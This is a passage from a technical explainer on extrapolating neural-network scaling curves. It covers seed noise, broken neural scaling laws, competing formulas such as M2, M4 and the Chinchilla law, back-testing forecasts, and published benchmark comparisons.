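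They also trained small transformers from scratch to turn English statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. The three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences that required the correct grammatical rule. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned a simpler wrong rule. If three in ten six-layer models had scored 0%, their average would also have been 70%, and a plot of averages would have shown no difference between the two sizes.

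### Using a limited number of runs

LCDB 1.1 took about 800,000 processor hours, even though most of its models were small. Nobody can measure large networks as densely, but a developer can save many runs by first searching for irregularities and then testing the ones found.

The developer first sweeps closely spaced sizes with one or two seeds each. If the sweep shows a possible dip, the developer runs ten new seeds each at the lowest point and at one size on either side, tests the fall and the rise at the 5% level, and accepts the dip only if both are significant. This test must exclude the results of the first sweep, since they determined where to look. The second step takes 30 new runs and can confirm changes of about 0.6 standard deviations. Running ten seeds at all 40 sizes would take 400 runs and could only confirm a rise of about two standard deviations, because of the correction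 for 780 pairs of sizes.

Each repeat should use the same test examples and, where possible, the same training data at every size. Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting weights a seed produces at different network sizes have no meaningful relation, so using the same seed for two sizes does not pair their weights.

The developer should plot the ten results individually before averaging them. If they form two clusters, ten runs are too few to measure the average. In the example with errors of 5% and 95%, if the runs split evenly between the two, the standard deviation is 45 points, so the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 9 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 500 runs.

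## Why a fit made before a break fails after it

An accurately measured curve can still give a bad forecast. Sometimes the formula cannot take the right shape. M1 and M2, for example, cannot produce a peak. Even a formula that can take the right shape may forecast badly, because the small runs can fit many different values of its constants, and the resulting curves separate at larger scales. Measurement noise also has a larger effect the further the forecast reaches.

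A more flexible formula helps only if the old one could not take the right shape, and running more seeds only reduces noise. If the small runs provide too little information to determine the formula's constants, the developer needs runs closer to the break or beyond it.

Once a larger run exists, the developer can investigate why the forecast missed it by refitting the formula with that run included. If the new fit still misses the large run, the formula has the wrong shape. If it matches every run, the developer can repeat the original fit, without the large run, using more seeds at the small sizes. If the forecast improves, noise probably caused the original error. If it is just as bad, the small runs probably contained too little information about the break.

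### Two curves that agree until the break

Compare a plain power law with a curve that has a break at x = 10,000:

y = x^(-0.1)

y = x^(-0.1) × (1 + (x/10,000)^(1/f))^(-0.4f)

On logarithmic axes, the slope of the second curve changes from −0.1 to −0.5 at the break. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. The curve is a BNSL with one break and no floor; the next section explains the full formula.

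| Scale | No break | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.628 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.482 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.387 | 0.302 |
| 100,000 | 0.316 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.251 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

At a scale of 1,000, the curve with the sharp break is only four parts in a trillion lower than the plain power law. If single runs vary by 1%, you would have to average about 6 × 10^18 of them to bring the standard error down to that difference. But at a scale of a million, one curve gives 0.25 and the other 0.04.

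The gradual break already lowers the error by almost 4% at a scale of 1,000, so precise measurements could reveal it, but a fitted power law can match most of the difference by changing its slope. A least-squares line through the errors at 10, 100 and 1,000 misses the middle point by only 1% and the other two by 0.5%, yet its forecast for a scale of a million is 0.23, almost six times too high.

Even a developer who detects the bend may be unable to tell where it leads. Well below the break, the second factor is approximately

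1 − 0.4f × (x/10,000)^(1/f)

With f = 1, this is approximately 1 − 0.00004x. A break at 20,000 with twice the change in slope gives the same approximation. The two curves differ by less than 0.1% at every scale up to 1,000, but at a scale of a million the error is 0.040 on the first and 0.011 on the second. Early measurements can therefore show that the curve is starting to bend, but not how steep it will become.

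### The four-digit addition experiment

Caballero and colleagues looked for this limit in real networks. They trained a small transformer, with one block and two attention heads, to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples. Each run took less than two hours on one GPU, so they could average over more than 1,000 seeds at each size. Averaging reduced the noise to about a thirtieth of that in a single run.

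The curve changed to a much steeper power law at around 415 examples. The fitted formula extrapolated accurately only when the fit included some runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times as many as at the break. Since the largest training set had 1,008 examples, the successful forecast extended to training sets at most 1.4 times as large as the largest one used in the fit.

To find out how much of this limit came from noise, they replaced the measurements with exact values calculated from the fitted curve. Without noise, the points used for the fit could stop earlier, but they still had to reach the break, which meant going up to at least 415 examples.

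Exact values from any stretch of such a smooth curve would be enough to determine its constants, but a computer usually stores a number to only about 16 digits. In the earlier example with a sharp break, the two curves differ by four parts in 10^22 at a scale of 100, which is far too little to store. The figure of 415 therefore depends on how sharp this break is and how the fitting software works. A more gradual break would be detectable at smaller scales.

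Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions:

- If a curve has a sufficiently sharp break, there is a limit to how small the largest fitted run can be, even with infinitely many seeds.
- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest run, no current method can extrapolate past it.
- Runs far below a sharp break are often useless for forecasting what happens above it.

The third conclusion has an exception when only one run lies above the break. That run alone cannot determine a slope, so the fit has to combine it with the earlier runs. The researchers extrapolated some curves accurately in this way.

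A developer may sometimes be able to reach the break with less compute by changing a quantity other than the one being scaled. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities at once, such as model size and data. Some of its breaks occur where a product of powers of these quantities reaches a fixed value, so changing the model's size changes the amount of data at which the break occurs.

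Whether using a larger model to reach a break saves compute depends on the powers of parameter count and number of examples that determine where the break occurs. Suppose it occurs when parameters times examples reaches a fixed value. A model ten times larger then needs a tenth of the data to reach the break, so the compute is the same. If the break instead occurs when the square of the parameter count times the number of examples reaches a fixed value, the larger model needs only a hundredth of the data and a tenth of the compute. The developer would have to know these powers in advance or measure them on a similar task.

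### Runs still on the first plateau

A fit most often lacks information because its runs have barely begun to learn. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varying model size and dataset size together on six image datasets and three text datasets. Their formula includes the random-guessing plateau, so it can take the right shape.

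It still extrapolated poorly from runs close to that plateau. This happened on three of the smaller image datasets, which contain aircraft, textures and stills from videos of human actions. The smallest training sets for aircraft and textures had fewer than four images per category.

A simplified version of their formula, with only a data term and no floor, shows why:

error = guessing error / √(1 + (n/n₀)^(2α))

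n is the number of training images, n₀ is the number at which the plateau ends, and α is the exponent of the power law that follows. With 100 equally common categories, the guessing error is 99%. The table compares a slow curve (α = 0.5, n₀ = 10,000) with a fast one (α = 1, n₀ = 1,414).

| Training images | Slow curve | Fast curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| 200 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | 29.8% | 1.4% |

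With a test set of 3,000 images, chance alone moves a measured error near 98.5% by about 0.2 points, which is roughly the gap between the curves at 100 images. The measurements therefore can't show whether the error at 100,000 images will be 30% or 1%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that forecasts were unstable when they had too few runs. Fitting their full formula requires at least two model sizes, two dataset sizes, and as many runs as the formula has constants (five for images, six for text). Extra runs at closely spaced small sizes can meet this requirement without much compute, but they add little information if they are all still on the plateau.

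### A floor or a drop still to come

A flat stretch later in the curve is harder to interpret because it may be either the floor or a second plateau before another drop. If the error is flat up to 10,000 examples, a curve with a sharp break at 20,000 fits just as well as one with a break at 20 million or no break at all.

The height of the flat stretch sometimes helps in judging whether error will fall later. A classifier with 99% error on 100 equally common categories is doing no better than guessing, so it has probably not started to learn. But an error that seems to level off at 40% could be at its floor, on a temporary plateau or declining very slowly.

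Fitting M2 always returns a value for the floor, but that value doesn't show whether a floor exists. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) simulated curves whose true floor was zero, with measurements laid out as in a typical published curve. The fitted floor accounted for between 1% and 98% of the error, depending on the curve's shape. Across 117 published curves, the median share was 96%, which a curve with no floor could also have produced.

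Ignatov compares this with estimating how many patients a treatment has cured. A patient who has not relapsed after a year may be cured or may relapse later, and a short study cannot show which.

Two formulas can also give very different floors for the same runs. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, added one constant, k, to the standard five-constant formula for language models, often called the Chinchilla law:

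L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. With k = 1, the new formula is the Chinchilla law. On Farseer, a published set of runs, the Chinchilla law gave a floor of 0.45 and the new formula gave 0.03. Both predicted held-out runs inside the measured range to within 1% on average.

A value of k below 1 makes the first term fall more slowly, so the formula can fit the same flattening with a lower floor. None of the runs were large enough to distinguish a slower fall from a higher floor. The researchers therefore do not take 0.03 as evidence that the loss can fall almost to zero.

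### How noise grows with distance

For a pure power law, we can calculate exactly how a measurement error affects the forecast. A least-squares line on logarithmic axes predicts a weighted sum of the measured log errors, and the weights depend only on the sizes. Lourie and colleagues give the weight on size j of K as

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where u_j is the logarithm of size j, ū is the average of these logarithms, u* is the logarithm of the target size and S is the sum of the squared differences u_j − ū.

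They fitted their scaling laws to models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The table applies the formula to these sizes and assumes independent noise of 2% in each measurement.

| Target size | Weights, smallest to largest model | Typical forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| 67 million | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 | 2.4% |
| 268 million | −1.1, −0.2, 0.7, 1.6 | 4.1% |
| 1.07 billion | −1.7, −0.4, 0.9, 2.2 | 5.9% |

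Even at 32 times the size of the largest fitted model, the noise only about triples. Missing a break causes a far larger error, as in the earlier example, where the forecast was almost six times too high.

The weights also show how bias in the measurements affects the forecast. Suppose poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 2% too high. Its weight is negative, so the forecast for 67 million parameters is 1% too low, and the forecast for 1.07 billion is 3.4% too low. Averaging over seeds would not remove this error, because poor tuning shifts the loss for every seed in the same direction.

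The largest model influences the forecast most, but its runs also take the most compute. Lourie and colleagues derived a way to divide the tuning budget between model sizes. If each step up in size quadruples the compute per run, the largest model should get about 80% as many runs as the next largest, so its runs take about three times as much compute in total. They have not yet tested this plan experimentally.

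These calculations assume a known floor. Lourie and colleagues tested what happens when the floor is unknown by comparing independent fits, each based on 128 runs at their four smallest sizes. The fits agreed well near the data, but their floors varied widely. The researchers conclude that estimates of the floor are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

The choice between fitting a separate error floor for each design and fitting one shared floor can change which design looks better. The floor is the level that the fitted error approaches as models grow. One study fitted scaling laws to transformers that normalise (rescale) their internal signals before each sublayer and to transformers that do so afterwards. Normalising afterwards appeared to win eventually, at sizes beyond those tested, when each design had its own floor, but normalising beforehand stayed ahead when they shared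 one. The runs gave no clear reason to prefer either assumption, so the researchers relied mainly on results within the measured range, where normalising beforehand was better.

The amount of noise also depends on what is scaled. Caballero and colleagues generally found more variation between seeds when they increased the number of parameters than when they increased the data. Seven sizes of the language model GPT-3 were enough to predict the score of the eighth and largest on some benchmark tasks, but they would have needed considerably more than seven for many others.

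An uncertainty band can show how noise affects a forecast, but it usually assumes that the formula is right. For example, the 90% band in Zhao and Ren's simulated runs widens with distance from the data, but they calculated it for a known floor and an unbroken power law, so it doesn't account for a possible break. Bayesian predictors, covered in a later section, can include many curve shapes at once.

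### Testing the forecast on runs that already exist

A back-test treats some completed runs as if they were still in the future:

1. Set aside the largest runs.
2. Choose the formula and fit it using only the smaller ones.
3. Predict the hidden runs and record how far each prediction misses, and in which direction.
4. Check whether the misses form a pattern, such as growing steadily with scale.
5. Repeat with the cut-off at several different sizes.

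Repeating the back-test at different cut-offs matters because a single cut-off may fall on a straight part of the curve. The table shows a back-test of the two broken curves from the earlier example, measured without noise at scales of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. In each row, a pure power law fitted to the points up to the cut-off predicts the error at ten times that scale.

| Largest fitted scale | Predicted scale | Gradual break | Sharp break |
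|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3% too high | Less than 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 25% too high | 3% too high |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 94% too high | 144% too high |

For the gradual break, the predictions in the first two rows are both too high, the second by much more, so a developer whose runs ended at 10,000 would have good reason to distrust a straight line. For the sharp break, the predictions in the same two rows are off by 3% or less, which could easily pass for noise, but the next prediction is more than twice the true error.

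Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated their test with many combinations of maximum model size and maximum dataset size. On ImageNet, they fitted their formula to models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters, trained on at most an eighth of the images. The predictions for larger runs were off by 4.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7%. In a similar test on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predictions were off by 0.5% on average.

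A fit can fail a back-test at a small cut-off and still succeed at a larger one. In the addition experiment, every fit that stopped below 720 examples would have failed, but fits that continued further succeeded. A developer should therefore look at how the misses change as the cut-off moves up. Misses that shrink suggest the fit now includes the current regime, while misses that grow in one direction suggest the curve is still bending away from the formula.

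### A recent back-test by compute

Videau and colleagues used the Farseer runs to test whether formulas fitted to training runs that used less compute could predict the results of runs that used more. They sorted the runs into 14 groups, each with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters. They held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, 112 in total, and fitted each formula once to all the remaining runs.

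| Formula | Average miss on the hidden runs |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 2.34% |
| Separate power law with a floor for each group | 0.99% |
| Farseer law, with nine constants | 0.80% |
| Skaling law, with six constants | 0.60% |

The Chinchilla law's good fit inside the measured range had not revealed its weakness. In a separate test on randomly held-out runs within that range, the law explained 99.5% of the variation in loss. But its errors grew towards the corners of the grid, where models were very large or very small for their data, and had opposite signs in neighbouring corners. The extra constant k removes most of this pattern by letting the effects of parameters and data interact.

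The Skaling law's advantage was much smaller on seven Farseer runs beyond the fitted range in both model size and data, where it missed by 2.31% on average and the Chinchilla law missed by 2.46%. On the researchers' own set of runs, the gap at long range was large, 0.70% against 5.17%, but that test had only three hidden runs. A formula that clearly wins a back-test at moderate range may therefore have little advantage at longer range.

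### What a passed back-test leaves open

A back-test checks extrapolation only over the difference in size between the fitted runs and the hidden ones. If the hidden runs are up to four times larger than the fitted ones, the back-test gives little evidence about a forecast for a run a hundred times larger. Where possible, the developer should use the same size ratio between the fitted and hidden runs as between the largest existing run and the planned one. This means fitting to very small models, which may still be on the first plateau or need much more tuning.

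Passing the test also doesn't rule out a break beyond the largest run, because a sharp break could have no detectable effect on the hidden runs. The Skaling law could not predict a peak there, since it always predicts a lower loss for more parameters or more data.

The test also loses its value if the developer uses it repeatedly to choose a formula. Someone who tries twenty formulas and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden runs has in effect fitted the formula to those runs. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by fitting the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, making their choices using models with 67 and 134 million, and keeping the models with 268 million for the final test. In that test, the law's predictions typically missed the best loss by about 0.004 bits per character. This is good evidence that the law extrapolates to models eight times larger than the largest in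 the fit, given the same data and the same careful tuning.

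## Choosing a formula that can bend

When a back-test shows that a formula has the wrong shape, the developer needs one that can bend in more ways. Each extra bend adds constants, and the developer has to estimate all of them from the available runs. The sensible choice is therefore the least flexible formula that can still reproduce the measured curve.

### M3: a power law with a shifted start

Researchers use the name M3 for two different formulas. Caballero and colleagues describe it as

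y = a (x + s)^(-b) + c

where s is the scale at which the model starts to improve. When x is much smaller than s, adding to x hardly changes x + s, so the error stays on a plateau. When x is much larger than s, the formula is almost the same as M2.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead tested

y = a (1/x + s)^b

This version has no starting plateau. It begins as a pure power law and levels off at a × s^b, so it needs no separate constant for the floor. The published M3 benchmark scores are for this version.

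In both versions, the error falls fastest at the start and each added example helps less than the one before, so neither can produce a plateau followed by a drop on linear axes. The shifted version shows a plateau only on logarithmic axes, which stretch out the small dataset sizes. But in the four-digit addition experiment, examples near the break helped more than earlier ones did.

### M4 and the rational form: leaving the guessing plateau

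Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 to cover the guessing plateau, the power law and the floor:

(y − c) / (g − y)^α = a x^(-b)

Here g is the error of random guessing, c is the floor, and α ≥ 0 controls how gradually the curve leaves the plateau. With α = 0 the formula is M2. With α = 1 it has a simple solution:

y = (c + g r) / (1 + r), where r = a x^(-b)

This is a weighted average of the guessing error and the floor, and the weight moves towards the floor as x grows. A developer usually knows g in advance, so M4 has four constants to fit.

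They tested M4 on an artificial task in which a simple classifier learned from points with 100 coordinates. Because 20% of the labels were wrong, the lowest possible error was known to be 20%. M2 gave the right power law only when they discarded all the sizes from before it began, while M4 worked with every cut-off they tried.

In 2019, Rosenfeld and colleagues modelled the same plateau with a rational form. An earlier example used a simplified version of it. The full form, for data and model size together, is equivalent to

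y = g × E / √(E² + η²), with E = n^(-p) + B m^(-q) + C

where n is the number of training examples and m the number of parameters. When E is much larger than η, the error stays near g. When E is much smaller than η, the error is about gE/η, a sum of two power laws and a floor.

The table compares two curves with the same plateau (90% error), the same final power law and no floor.

| Training examples | M4 with α = 1 | Rational form |
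|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81.8% | 89.6% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 63.6% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.89% | 0.90% |

The curves differ by almost 19 points at 1,000 examples, so a fit that relies on runs near the bend depends heavily on the developer's choice of formula. M4 can leave the plateau as abruptly as the rational form if α is about 0.5. The rational form has no constant for the shape of the bend, and Rosenfeld and colleagues say they chose that shape for convenience. In their later pruning study, they found that an adapted version missed the bend near the unpruned error, so their pruning law uses a different formula.

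### Why none of these formulas can draw a peak

A curve with a peak passes through some error levels three times. In the earlier sequence of 30%, 22%, 27% and 15%, the error falls below 25%, rises above it and then falls below it again.

M4's curve can cross a given error level only once. If y is 25%, for example, the left side of its equation is a fixed number, and a x^(-b) equals that number at only one value of x. The same is true of M1, M2 and both versions of M3: each has a single solution for x at each error level. In the rational form, E shrinks steadily as the data or the model grows, and the error shrinks with it.

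Rosenfeld and colleagues built this limit in deliberately. One of their criteria for a formula was that error must never rise with scale, although they note in a footnote that it does start to rise at some point that differs between datasets.

### The BNSL formula

A broken neural scaling law, or BNSL, multiplies a power law by one extra factor for each break:

y = a + b x^(-c0) × (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(-c1 f1) × … × (1 + (x/dn)^(1/fn))^(-cn fn)

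The letters have different meanings from those in M2:

- n is the number of breaks. With n = 0, the formula is M2.
- a is the floor.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c0 is the steepness of the first segment, which has slope −c0 on logarithmic axes once the floor is subtracted.
- d1 to dn are the scales at which the breaks occur.
- c1 to cn are the changes in steepness at the breaks. A positive value makes the curve fall faster, and a negative value makes it flatten or rise.
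- f1 to fn set how gradual the breaks are.

Well below d1, the first factor is almost exactly 1 and has almost no effect. Well above d1, it is close to (x/d1)^(-c1), so the slope becomes −(c0 + c1). At d1 itself, the slope is halfway through this change. Going from 10% to 90% of the change requires increasing the scale by a factor of 81^f. This factor is about 1.6 when f = 0.1 and 81 when f = 1.

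If the curve starts on the guessing plateau, c0 is zero and b is the guessing error minus the floor. Caballero and colleagues took the idea of a smoothly broken power law from astrophysics, where researchers use it for quantities such as the energies of cosmic-ray electrons. They note that a one-break version had already appeared in a 2021 paper on transfer learning, but was not fitted to data there.

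### A curve that falls, rises and falls again

Suppose c0 = 0.3, c1 = −0.5 and c2 = 0.6. The three segments then have these slopes:

- first segment: −0.3
- between the breaks: −(0.3 − 0.5) = +0.2
- last segment: −(0.3 − 0.5 + 0.6) = −0.4

The table uses these values with breaks at 1,000 and 100,000, both with f = 0.2. The floor is zero, and b is 1.

| Scale | Error | Slope on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|
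| 10 | 50.1% | −0.30 |
| 100 | 25.1% | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | −0.05 |
| 10,000 | 20.0% | +0.20 |
| 100,000 | 29.1% | −0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.6% | −0.40 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.0% | −0.40 |

A power law through the first two rows predicts 6.3% at a scale of 10,000, less than a third of the true error. The curve has its minimum at about 1,080 and its peak, 29.3%, at about 87,000. These turning points are not exactly at the breaks, because the curve turns where its slope passes through zero, while a break is where half of the change in slope has happened.

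### Counting the constants

A BNSL has three constants (a, b and c0) plus three for each break.

| Formula | Constants to fit | Can start on a plateau | Can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 | No | No |
| M2 | 3 | No | No |
| M3, shifted version | 4 | Yes | No |
| M4, known guessing error | 4 | Yes | No |
| Rational form, data only, known guessing error | 3 | Yes | No |
| BNSL with one break | 6 | Yes | Yes |
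| BNSL with two breaks | 9 | Yes | Yes |

A curve that falls, rises and falls again needs two breaks and therefore nine constants. Lourie and colleagues fitted their scaling law to four model sizes, and Kim and colleagues had only four in total. GPT-3 has eight sizes, so even if a developer used all of them, infinitely many two-break curves could pass through all eight points.

A formula with one break has six constants, so the seven GPT-3 sizes that Caballero and colleagues used for fitting are barely enough. Another of their examples plots a language model's score against the length of text it can read, at only four lengths. They held out at least one of these, which left at most three points for fitting six constants. Unless they fixed some constants beforehand, the forecast depended partly on where the search for the constants started.

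Prior knowledge reduces the number of constants to fit. If the curve starts on a known guessing plateau, c0 and b are no longer free, and a curve with one break needs only four constants. If the floor is also known, it needs three. Learning curves over dataset size are easier to fit than those over model size, because a developer can train the same model on as many different subsets as the budget allows.

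### Fitting a BNSL

Caballero and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Try a coarse grid of values for all the constants and keep the combination with the smallest squared error on logarithms.
2. Start a standard nonlinear least-squares search from that combination.
3. To choose the number of breaks, hide the largest few of the runs available for fitting, fit the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keep the number that predicts the hidden runs best.
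4. Use the same test to decide how many of the smallest runs to leave out.

Step 4, called cropping, helps when a sharp early break comes before a gradual one. Leaving out the runs below the sharp break removes that break and its three constants from the formula. The developer should use the hidden runs to decide whether to crop, because a small change in slope is hard to see by eye.

The grid search soon takes a lot of compute, because trying ten values for each constant means testing a million combinations with one break and a billion with two. Choosing the number of breaks also requires hiding some runs from the fit. If two of seven runs are hidden, only five remain to determine the six constants of a one-break formula.

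The squared error in steps 1 and 2 compares log(y + 1) with log(ŷ + 1) to keep the calculation stable. For error rates between 0 and 1, this mostly measures absolute gaps rather than relative ones. Missing an error of 0.40 by 0.04 counts almost ten times as much as missing one of 0.10 by 0.01, although both misses are 10%. The fit therefore gives the low errors at large scales less weight than the final RMSLE score does.

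In their 2026 follow-up on scaling several quantities at once, Caballero and colleagues replaced the 1 with 10^-16, which makes the gaps relative again. They also penalised large exponents and started the search from 20 random points. After using the held-out runs to choose the number of breaks, they refit the formula to all the runs.

*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) fits a one-break BNSL to training curves, which have a measurement at every step. Even with so many points, the original fitting procedure was unstable. The revised version sets the floor to zero, works entirely with logarithms and estimates starting values instead of searching a grid. It also thins out the measurements so that they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, because the late steps would otherwise dominate the fit.

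### Benchmark results

Caballero and colleagues scored BNSL on a benchmark of 72 image tasks and 20 language tasks released by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. In the image tasks, a network first trains on photographs from JFT-300M, a private Google collection. It then learns a new classification task from 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per category. The learning curve plots its error on the new task against the amount of data in the first stage.

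The table shows how often each formula gave the most accurate extrapolation.

| Formula | Image tasks | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2.78% | 10% |
| M2 | 4.17% | 5% |
| M3 | 9.72% | 10% |
| M4 | 13.89% | 0% |
| BNSL | 69.44% | 75% |

Some of the margins were large. For a big residual network classifying ImageNet from ten examples per category, the RMSLE was 0.127 with M2, 0.031 with M4 and 0.007 with BNSL.

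No forecast in the benchmark reaches beyond twice the largest fitted size, because each formula is fitted to sizes up to half the maximum and tested on the rest. The five translation tasks each have only one held-out size. Caballero and colleagues also show successful forecasts over much longer distances, including one of GPT-4's loss on computer code from runs with less than a hundred-thousandth of its compute, though that example also has only one held-out run.

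The language result depends on which scores for M4 are used. Caballero and colleagues obtained theirs by correspondence, and some are worse than those Alabdulmohsin and colleagues published. On three language tasks that count as wins for BNSL, the published M4 error is lower than BNSL's:

| Task | M4, published | M4, by correspondence | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, 28 encoder and 6 decoder layers | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
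| Unit conversion, two examples | 0.0029 | 0.0076 | 0.0070 |
| Linguistic mappings, two examples | 0.0092 | 0.0106 | 0.0095 |

With the published scores, BNSL would be best on 12 of the 20 language tasks (60%), still well ahead. The gap on linguistic mappings is smaller than the measurement uncertainty.

### Where BNSL did badly

BNSL's success varied by image dataset. It was best on 16 of the 18 tasks that used Birds 200 (photographs of bird species), 15 of 18 for ImageNet, 11 of 18 for CIFAR-100 and only 8 of 18 for Caltech101 (photographs of objects).

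The worst results came from the MLP-Mixer, an image network built from fully connected layers. The table gives the RMSLE for its two sizes on Caltech101.

| Network and examples per category | M1 | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 5 | 0.243 | 0.073 | 0.019 |
| Larger, 5 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.163 |
| Smaller, 10 | 0.135 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| Larger, 10 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.213 |
| Smaller, 25 | 0.083 | 0.165 | 0.193 |
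| Larger, 25 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.149 |

BNSL had the lowest error in only one of the six cases, though by a wide margin. In the other five, a plain power law had the lowest error or came within 0.001 of it. The best formula can therefore differ even between similar curves from the same network and dataset.

After inspecting the plots, Caballero and colleagues suggest that the largest fitted run in these cases was near or before a break. With so few points, the fit could not separate a real break from noise. They measured this limit with four-digit addition. A power law avoids part of the problem because it has no break to fit to noise. They give the same explanation for some poor forecasts on language tasks. BNSL's largest relative loss was on unit conversion with one example, where its error was 0.0107 and M3's was 0.0015.

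### Fits to double descent and to a pruning curve

Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to two double-descent curves that Nakkiran and colleagues had measured with translation transformers. The curve for network width needed two breaks. Since a fit needs runs near each break, the large-scale forecast continues a second descent already visible in the measurements. The forecast is therefore not evidence that BNSL could have predicted the peak from the first descent.

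They also fitted one of the ImageNet pruning curves from Rosenfeld and colleagues' study, for networks trained on a quarter of the images. BNSL can follow the dips that caused problems for the earlier law because its slope can change sign. A fitted rise would continue forever, but that doesn't matter here because density cannot exceed 1.

However, the fit describes only a single network's error at different densities. Its constants do not carry over to a wider network, so it does not solve the original problem of predicting the error of large networks from small ones.

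The paper's general rule is that held-out points lie at larger values on the horizontal axis, which in this plot means higher densities. The fit would then predict the error of lightly pruned networks from that of heavily pruned ones. Iterative pruning produces the lightly pruned networks first, so this forecast would test whether the formula has a suitable shape but would save no training. A forecast from high density to low, or from one network to another, would be more useful.

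### Can enough breaks fit anything?

The obvious objection to BNSL is that a formula with enough breaks can match any curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for the formula. Caballero and colleagues acknowledged this in 2022, and their 2026 paper proves that BNSL can match any continuous curve over a finite range as closely as required. On logarithmic axes and without the floor, a BNSL has the same form as a neural network with one hidden unit for each break. By a standard theorem, such networks can approximate any continuous curve if they have enough hidden units.

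They reply that real curves need few breaks and that they judge the formula on held-out points. The held-out points are the stronger argument, because a flexible formula that merely followed the noise would usually extrapolate badly. The small number of breaks is less persuasive. Nearly all the fits use one break, but the authors generally plot only the region around a single break and recommend cropping away earlier ones, so these fits cannot show how many breaks the whole curve has.

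The 2026 paper also compares the unified formula, which covers several quantities at once, with three versions that leave out some of its structure. All four can approximate the same curves given enough breaks, so the comparison helps separate flexibility from accuracy in extrapolation. On 23 image tasks, the full formula was the most accurate for 60.87%, and the next best version for 21.74%. On nine language tasks, the figures were 88.89% and 11.11%. The version closest to the original BNSL, which simply multiplies factors together and has no floor, was best on 8.70% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks.

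These comparisons suggest that good extrapolation depends mainly on which shapes a formula tends to produce when fitted to sparse data. A formula must be able to represent a peak if the curve has one, but that alone doesn't make its forecast accurate.

### A simpler formula for an upward turn

One of the shapes built into the 2026 formula is useful on its own. Caballero and colleagues observed that when error stops falling and starts to rise, the turn always seems to follow a sum of two power laws:

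y = b x^(-c) + g x^h

The first term falls with scale and the second rises. The formula is a special case of a one-break BNSL without a floor, and it has four constants instead of five because the slopes on either side determine how gradual the turn is. For slopes of −0.3 and +0.2, the change in slope goes from 10% to 90% complete over about a 6,600-fold increase in scale. The first break in the worked example has the same two slopes but takes only a 2.4-fold increase. If the observation holds generally, real upward turns are much more gradual than that one and give more warning.

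To test it, they trained a small network while varying its learning rate, the size of its starting weights and the number of training steps. They compared two formulas with the same number of constants, one with sums for the turns and one without. The RMSLE on held-out points was 0.051 with the sums and 0.081 without them. On the points used for fitting, it was almost equal, at 0.035 and 0.038. This is good evidence that the sums help with settings such as the learning rate, but the experiment did not vary the amount of data or the model's size.

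A sum of two power laws cannot produce a peak. On logarithmic axes, its curve can only bend upwards, because the rising term eventually dominates and nothing brings the error down again. A developer who expects a second descent still needs a formula with another break.

In the 2026 paper, one task with a sudden drop required a network to find which 4 of 40 bits determine the answer. Here, the researchers needed a separate constant for the sharpness of the break. When they fixed this constant at 1, both the fit and the extrapolation became poor in part of the range.

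### How other researchers have used BNSL

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven dataset sizes from 2,500 to 160,000 materials and three seeds per size. The exponent rose from 0.15–0.18 before the break to 0.38–0.42 after it. The break came at roughly 27,000 to 52,000 materials, depending on the network.

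They chose the formula with AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants, especially when there are few measurements. In the standard version of this score, going from three constants to four with seven measurements is worthwhile only if it cuts the mean squared miss more than sevenfold. A full one-break BNSL has six constants, and with seven measurements the penalty involves a division by zero. (The paper prints the fit term with the wrong sign. Taken literally, the formula would always select the plain power law, so this must be a misprint.)

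The winning formula was a BNSL cut down to three constants. It has no floor, which is reasonable because the training data come from calculations without random noise. It also fixes f at 1 and uses one constant for both the height of the curve and the position of the break. For one of the networks, this forces the loss at the break to be about 0.83, so the estimated break position partly reflects the curve's height, not just where it bends.

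The steepening does not depend on this choice, since straight lines through the first three and last three points also had different slopes. But the final exponent is partly an extrapolation. For the same network, the largest dataset was only three times the dataset size at the break. With f = 1, three quarters of the change in slope had happened by that size, so the fitted slope there was about −0.35, compared with a final value of −0.42. The researchers did not hold out any larger datasets, so their result describes the measured curve but does not test a forecast.

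When they also varied model size, networks with about 1 million parameters followed a simple power law in data, but the break reappeared in larger networks. A developer who measured only the smaller networks would have had no reason to choose a formula with a break.

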